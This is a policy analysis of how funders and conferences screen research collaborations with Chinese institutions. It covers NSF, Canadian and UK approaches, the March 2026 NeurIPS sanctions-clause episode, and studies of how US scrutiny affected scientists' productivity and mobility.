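Suppose a professor has a public grant to improve multi-object tracking for studying animals. Drones need the same kind of tracking. A former student who now works at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an offers a faster algorithm and some test footage, and the two plan a paper. The university has been on the US Entity List since 2001, according to DXY, and is also on Canada's list.

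Under the NSF's proposed ban, the professor could not use the grant for the paper, and the university would not have to decide whether the algorithm helps drones. Applying the ban would take a few minutes if somebody asked before the two began work. If the former student worked instead at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which is not listed itself but has a director from a defence conglomerate, searching the lists by name would find nothing.

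The first phase of the TRUST framework covers only quantum technology, so it would have missed the tracking paper. If the NSF had extended the framework to AI, its staff would have seen a proposal about animals from a professor with no Chinese post or funding. They might have noticed the possible use in drones and asked for conditions. But the former student appeared only after the award, so they would not have known about the link to Xi'an unless the NSF reviewed the project again.

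In Canada, the funder would ask whether the project advances a listed technology. It does, because the list includes computer vision under AI, so the project could not receive the grant with a researcher from a listed university taking part. The same two people could go ahead if they used existing software to count salmon.

While the former student stayed in Xi'an, British officials would have a decision to make only if the work involved export-controlled technology. Otherwise the professor's university would decide, and it could ask RCAT for advice. If the student wanted to spend a year in the British laboratory, the visit would probably need an ATAS certificate, and the student's link to a university known for military drones would count against the application.

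| System | New tracking algorithm | Counting salmon with existing software | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF ban, as proposed | Forbidden on NSF money | Forbidden on NSF money | The lists, applied by the university |
| TRUST, first phase | Not reviewed | Not reviewed | NSF staff, for quantum proposals only |
| Canada | Refused | Allowed | The funder, after a statement by the applicants |
| United Kingdom, with no visit | Up to the university | Up to the university | The university, with advice if it asks |

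Canada's policy gives the most sensible pair of answers. It would do worse on a salmon project that sent unpublished sonar data to Xi'an, because it tests whether research would advance a technology, and a partner can also benefit from data. A reviewer who read the project plan could catch the data transfer.

### Where each design fails

A ban based on lists works only as well as the lists do, and governments weigh more than security when compiling them. Commerce kept DeepSeek off the Entity List to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Courts can also remove names, as one did with WuXi AppTec. An NSF grant holder would have to follow each change, even though the partner's research was the same. Gaps in the lists can also be large, as with the Pentagon's omission of Central South University's powder metallurgy laboratory.

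A ban could also make joint papers, the best public record of who works with whom, less reliable for screening. Many Chinese scientists hold posts at more than one institution, and one who wants to keep an American co-author has a reason to name only the institution that isn't banned. Others may leave a name off a paper altogether.

Case-by-case review avoids these problems, but how well it works depends on who does it. Professors tend to trust people they trained, and universities want the grant. The University of Tennessee's long collaboration with Central South University continued through years of official warnings, which suggests that universities were not reviewing such ties rigorously. Two universities can also reach opposite decisions about the same laboratory, so a partner that one refuses can approach the other.

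Reviewers at the funding agency have less to gain from approving a project, and the work may take fewer staff than it seems. Suppose a funder makes 10,000 awards a year, of which 1,000 involve a foreign partner in a sensitive field. Spending a day on each of those would take about 8,000 hours, or a year's work for four people. Finding four people who can read Chinese procurement notices and understand radar would be harder than paying them. Even a one-day review could sit in a queue for weeks, and a postdoctoral researcher with another job offer may take it in the meantime.

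Bans and project reviews suit different partners. For a PLA institute or a weapons laboratory, a review adds little and a ban saves time. A large civilian university with one missile department needs a review of the particular group, the data it will receive and the people it will send. The NSF's proposal would treat both kinds of institution alike once they are on a list. The NSF could instead keep the flat ban for military bodies and defence laboratories and review projects with the other listed institutions under TRUST, provided that grant holders had to report new foreign partners during the award as well as before it.

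## What screening costs research: the NeurIPS sanctions clause and studies of US–China collaboration

The NSF's ban would apply only to researchers it funds. A leading conference's rules affect more people, because almost everyone in the field wants to publish there. In March 2026 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest meetings in AI research, told authors that it could not review papers from institutions under US sanctions. It linked to a search tool that listed many more institutions than the law required NeurIPS to refuse. The organisers corrected the link within four days, but some of the damage remained.

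Chinese institutions had a lot to lose from the sanctions clause. According to an AI World analysis cited by The Wire China, China presented more papers at NeurIPS than the United States in 2025, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor.

### Five days in March

On 23 March the NeurIPS Foundation, the Californian non-profit that runs the conference, released its 2026 handbook, which said the foundation could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions compliance. Reuters reported that the rule effectively banned the chip maker SMIC and Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference.

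On Wednesday the China Computer Federation, a professional society, called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and stop reviewing for it.

By Thursday, researchers were refusing roles at the conference. Two Tencent researchers, Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, declined senior positions. Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois, who had reviewed for NeurIPS since 2020, refused this time. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, also refused, although she had no tie to a listed institution or a sanctioned country. On Thursday, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*).

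On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS. Its *Statement* (2026) redirected the funds to domestic conferences and to foreign ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars". It also barred researchers from citing papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 as representative achievements when applying for CAST projects.

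NeurIPS apologised that day and replaced the link. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never intended to restrict participation beyond its legal obligations (NeurIPS, 2026).

### A search tool that covered too many lists

American law limits what the foundation can do for some authors. Americans generally may not provide services to anyone on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps that list and several weaker ones, and its public search tool covers them all. One weaker list covers companies that the Treasury connects with China's military-industrial complex, including Huawei, SMIC, Hikvision and SenseTime. Americans may not buy those companies' shares, but the listing does not stop anyone from reviewing their papers.

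The NeurIPS handbook linked to a sanctions database, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. A Huawei engineer who searched it for the company would have found a match and concluded that NeurIPS would reject their paper, because the foundation had treated every match as the same prohibition.

Accounts differ on which lists the tool covered. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reports that it also included the Commerce Department's Entity List. OFAC's tool does not cover that list, though a separate government search page does. The mistake would be the same either way, since the Entity List does not forbid publishing a listed company's research.

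The confusion also appeared in news coverage. An AI-generated digest beside Caixin's story put Huawei, SenseTime and SMIC on the SDN list. They were not on it, which is why NeurIPS could readmit them by narrowing its rule to SDNs.

The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, refuses only SDNs and anyone the foundation "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". It accepts authors from institutions marked "Non-SDN", the label OFAC's tool gives to names on its less restrictive lists. The rule still affects some Chinese institutions, because by Tang's count the SDN list includes about 873 Chinese entities. It is also vague about affiliation, which could mean anything from employment to a visiting post, and it wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

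Even this version may be stricter than the law requires. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. According to Caixin's digest, ordinary peer review and copy-editing were allowed, but rewriting or co-authoring a paper might not be. That decision concerned embargoed countries and may not protect work for a named SDN. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London who was born in Iran, told The Transmitter that the handbook could at least have said whether the organisers had asked OFAC for an exemption.

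Some researchers proposed moving the NeurIPS foundation out of American jurisdiction. Moving only the conference would not be enough, because the foundation still has to obey American law even though the 2026 conference is in Sydney.

Neither version of the rule helps much in screening for military end use. The corrected rule does not mention the Entity List, which includes the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Authors whom NeurIPS turns away can also post their papers online the next day, so they lose little except the reviewers' comments, the prestige and the chance to meet people.

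### What lasted after the apology

CAST kept its policy after the correction. The policy did not ban participation, and CAST said it would still recognise the influence of NeurIPS papers that Chinese professional societies had evaluated fairly. But researchers had to guess how their employers would treat a NeurIPS paper in a promotion or grant application. A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair, a senior reviewing role, told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared that others would call submitting "politically incorrect" and that their careers would suffer.

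According to the same scientist, CAST and other Chinese scientific bodies approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences within weeks to discuss how to make those conferences more competitive. If this succeeds, some papers that American researchers now hear about and question in person will go to meetings that few Americans attend.

It is unclear how many authors stayed away. There appears to be no public breakdown of the 2026 submissions by country, and attendance figures do not exist yet because the conference runs from 6 to 13 December 2026 across Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. In 2025, the main track received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

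Indirect evidence suggests that Chinese researchers did not leave in large numbers. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 workshop proposals, which it called a significant increase on the year before, though it did not say where they came from. The organising committee includes people from Peking University and Ant Group. According to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) ("NeurIPS 2026 spans three continents for the first time; Liu Tie-Yan is the first invited speaker from a domestic institution"), Liu Tie-Yan, who leads the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy, is due to be the first person based at a mainland Chinese university or institute to give an invited talk at the main venue, in Sydney. But one prominent invitation is weak evidence about thousands of ordinary authors, and the organisers had reasons to want a visible Chinese presence this year.

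The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) offers a rough comparison. In 2026 the China Computer Federation downgraded it from its top category to the second, which can affect promotions at Chinese universities. Chinese authors still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* ("IJCAI 2026 in review") from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. The article concludes that the federation's rankings may matter less than people assume. That is plausible, but the article does not give the previous year's figure, so the downgrade may still have reduced Chinese submissions. A lower ranking is also a milder signal than a call for a boycott.

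Visas seem to have been a bigger obstacle at IJCAI. An Bo, one of its programme organisers, attributed the low Chinese turnout in Bremen largely to visa refusals at a consulate in Guangzhou. Researchers who study the effects of American scrutiny also have trouble separating them from the effects of visa policy.

### Two campaigns that began in 2018

The best evidence on how scrutiny harms research comes from two earlier American campaigns. The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to pursue economic espionage, and also used it to prosecute academics accused of hiding Chinese ties. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, also began asking universities to investigate grant holders it suspected of concealing foreign posts or money. By March 2023, according to *Science* magazine, the NIH had raised concerns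 about 246 scientists, most of them Asian, and 103 had lost their jobs.

Both were government campaigns that examined ties to China broadly rather than screening for military end use. Their effects are a fair warning to universities but a poor estimate of how much turning down one weapons laboratory would harm research.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined how the NIH investigations affected scientists in the United States. The study followed the publications of more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021, comparing those who had worked with partners in China with those whose partners were in other foreign countries. After the investigations began, the scientists with partners in China became less productive relative to the others. The gap was clearer when the study considered the papers' influence as well as their number.

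The choice of comparison group matters because the last two years of the data fall in the pandemic. In an invented example, scientists with Chinese partners go from ten papers to eight, while those with French or Japanese partners go from ten to nine. Laboratory closures could explain the one paper that both groups lost, so only the second paper lost by scientists with Chinese partners would need a separate explanation. But the comparison can't remove the effects of disruptions specific to China. China kept its borders nearly closed until January 2023, and in May 2020 the United States barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to military-civil fusion.

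Jia and colleagues found larger declines in fields that had received more NIH money before 2018, as one would expect if the NIH's actions were to blame. Declines were also larger in fields that collaborated more with China, but closed borders could have caused that too. They wrote that the investigations "coincide" with the decline, and that wording seems about right. The decline is still striking because it appeared across a much larger group than the few hundred people the NIH investigated. In interviews, scientists said they had become more cautious about Chinese partners even when nobody had accused them of anything.

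### Students, citations and Chinese names

Part of *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) avoids the effects of the pandemic. It uses CVs to compare the choices of ethnically Chinese graduate students with those of other students as US–China relations worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to attend an American PhD programme, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. In both cases, more of them went to other English-speaking countries.

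This study measures the effect of the political climate as a whole. The 16% can't be attributed to investigations of scientists, because the study period begins before the China Initiative and the State Department shortened some Chinese students' visas in 2018. Covid can't explain it either. The move towards other English-speaking countries makes it less likely that students had come to prefer staying at home.

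Flynn and colleagues also found that ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States became 2 to 6% less productive. Because the comparison is by ethnicity, the estimate does not separate the effects of official scrutiny from those of ordinary hostility towards Chinese people. The distinction matters to a university designing a screening process, because the university controls only the screening.

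Scientists in China began citing American research much less, while American scientists cited Chinese research as often as before. The average productivity of researchers in China did not seem to fall as a result.

Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) found more harm on the Chinese side in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* They compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans before the China Initiative with those who had not. After 2018, the quality of the first group's papers and co-authors fell relative to the second's. The fall was largest for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans led. Researchers with earlier US ties also moved towards other co-authors and more basic research.

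The two studies can both be right, because Aghion and colleagues looked at researchers who had American partners to lose, while Flynn and colleagues estimated an average for scientists in China, most of whom had none. The pandemic may also have distorted Aghion's comparison, since Chinese researchers with American partners may have depended more on travel than their colleagues did.

Newer counts show that collaboration has continued to decline, but they don't establish why. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that AI collaboration between the US and China peaked in 2019, The Wire China reported in 2026. Scrutiny began in 2018 and the pandemic in 2020, so either could have caused the decline.

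Studies of co-authors' deaths avoid the problem, because the deaths have nothing to do with geopolitics. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. Most foreign co-authors are not stars, so losing one probably does less harm. But the result supports Britta Glennon, who co-wrote *Building a Wall Around Science* and said in 2026 that losing a collaborator "permanently hurts their productivity".

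### Fear among Chinese-American scientists

Publication counts miss scientists who still publish but have stopped applying for grants or plan to leave. For *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin in tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. Some 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. The survey also found that 65% worried about collaborating with China and 86% thought it had become harder to recruit top international students.

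The survey had no comparison group or earlier wave. Frightened people may also have been more likely to answer, so 72% may overstate how common the fear was. Because people who think about leaving may not leave, the researchers also tracked addresses on scientific papers, and found a steady rise in the number of Chinese-origin scientists moving back to China. That rise began well before 2018, when Chinese universities were already offering better salaries and laboratories, so only the later part could be due to scrutiny.

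More recent accounts describe the same caution. Ren Mengye of New York University, NeurIPS's communications chair in 2025, told The Wire China that people worry whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A computer scientist at a leading public university said it had become very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University. He does only public research, yet limits his contacts with Chinese colleagues because "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side".

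### Co-authors under scrutiny at the NIH and NASA

In 2026 American agencies began to question co-authorship with foreign researchers. Since 2003 the NIH has required grant holders to get approval for a "foreign component", meaning a significant scientific part of the project performed outside the United States. Some NIH units now seem to treat a co-author's foreign address as a foreign component, even if all the work took place in America. *US Researchers Face New Limits On Publishing With Foreign Collaborators* (Brainard, 2026) reports that these units have been privately telling grant holders to ask permission before publishing with anyone affiliated with a foreign institution.

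Some grant holders said the NIH had asked them to remove published papers with foreign co-authors from their annual progress reports. *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), citing *Science*, reports that one NIH institute also wanted universities to promise that Americans who wrote flagged papers would not work with their foreign co-authors again. Listing a visiting student who has gone home, or a foreign colleague who supplied a cell line, as a co-author could therefore cause a problem.

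The NIH had not publicly issued formal guidance, and Rock-Torcivia's article includes no reply from the agency. Universities drew their own conclusions, and Washington University warned its staff that the NIH was flagging progress reports that listed authors outside the United States.

NASA responded to reports that it had warned grant holders about their papers with researchers in China by saying that it had neither reinterpreted the Wolf Amendment nor issued new guidance, and that it had applied the restriction consistently since 2011. It also said that it had started a "rigorous research security program" in the autumn of 2025, with active monitoring and close coordination with law enforcement. These statements could both be true if NASA had begun to enforce an old rule against people who had never known it to affect them. Some universities have gone further than the law's wording. Northwestern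 advised NASA-funded researchers that anyone connected to a Chinese institution, whatever their nationality, could not take part.

The NIH's approach is a very blunt check for military ties, because the reported rule would treat an epidemiologist in Copenhagen like one at a PLA medical university. About 30% of NIH-funded papers in 2017 had both American and foreign authors. If the agency funded 100,000 papers a year and spent an hour on each one with a foreign author, the checks would take 30,000 hours, or a year's work for about 15 people, and most of that time would go to authors in allied countries.

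Observers told *Science* that researchers now have a reason to leave foreign co-authors off their papers, which would also hide the collaborations from screeners.

### Are the costs worth paying?

Supporters of scrutiny can accept all of these findings and still argue that a 2 to 6% fall in some scientists' output is worthwhile if it keeps one important weapons technology from the PLA for a few years. Studies of papers also can't measure the security gains, which leave no publication record. Those gains may be large, since documents attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering say that one American professor's long partnership helped develop advanced weapons materials. Aghion and colleagues' results even suggest that the policy worked as some of its backers hoped, because the Chinese researchers who lost American partners did weaker work.

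Supporters can also point to the results of the investigations. By *Science*'s count, universities found nothing to support the NIH's suspicions in only 14 of the 246 cases. Many researchers had concealed foreign posts or money, and a funder can't judge a partnership it doesn't know about. The FBI argues that China's talent programmes let people keep their American jobs so that they can pass on unpublished data and methods.

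This argument is weaker for military end use than it seems, because the NIH funds medical research and its cases mostly concerned disclosure. Hiding a second salary from a funder is serious misconduct, but it does not mean the PLA received anything.

Critics reply that screening mainly hurts the country that does it. The United States relies on foreign scientists more than China does, and most of its leading AI researchers were born or educated abroad. A student who chooses Toronto or Beijing over Stanford is lost to American laboratories for decades, and a small annual change in admissions will take years to show up in publications. Chinese researchers are also now the largest group at NeurIPS, so Americans lose more by keeping their distance than they did when few papers there came from China.

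The critics argue more persuasively against broad scrutiny than against refusing particular partners. None of these studies isolates the effect on research of turning down a defence laboratory, and there is no reason to think that such a refusal would frighten a chemist who has never worked with one. Researchers are frightened by uncertainty about which ties are acceptable, combined with penalties that can end a career. The NIH's private instructions create more of that uncertainty than even a strict published rule would. Because NeurIPS had published its rule, researchers could see that the list was wrong and the organisers could correct it in public, which limited the harm from the mistake.
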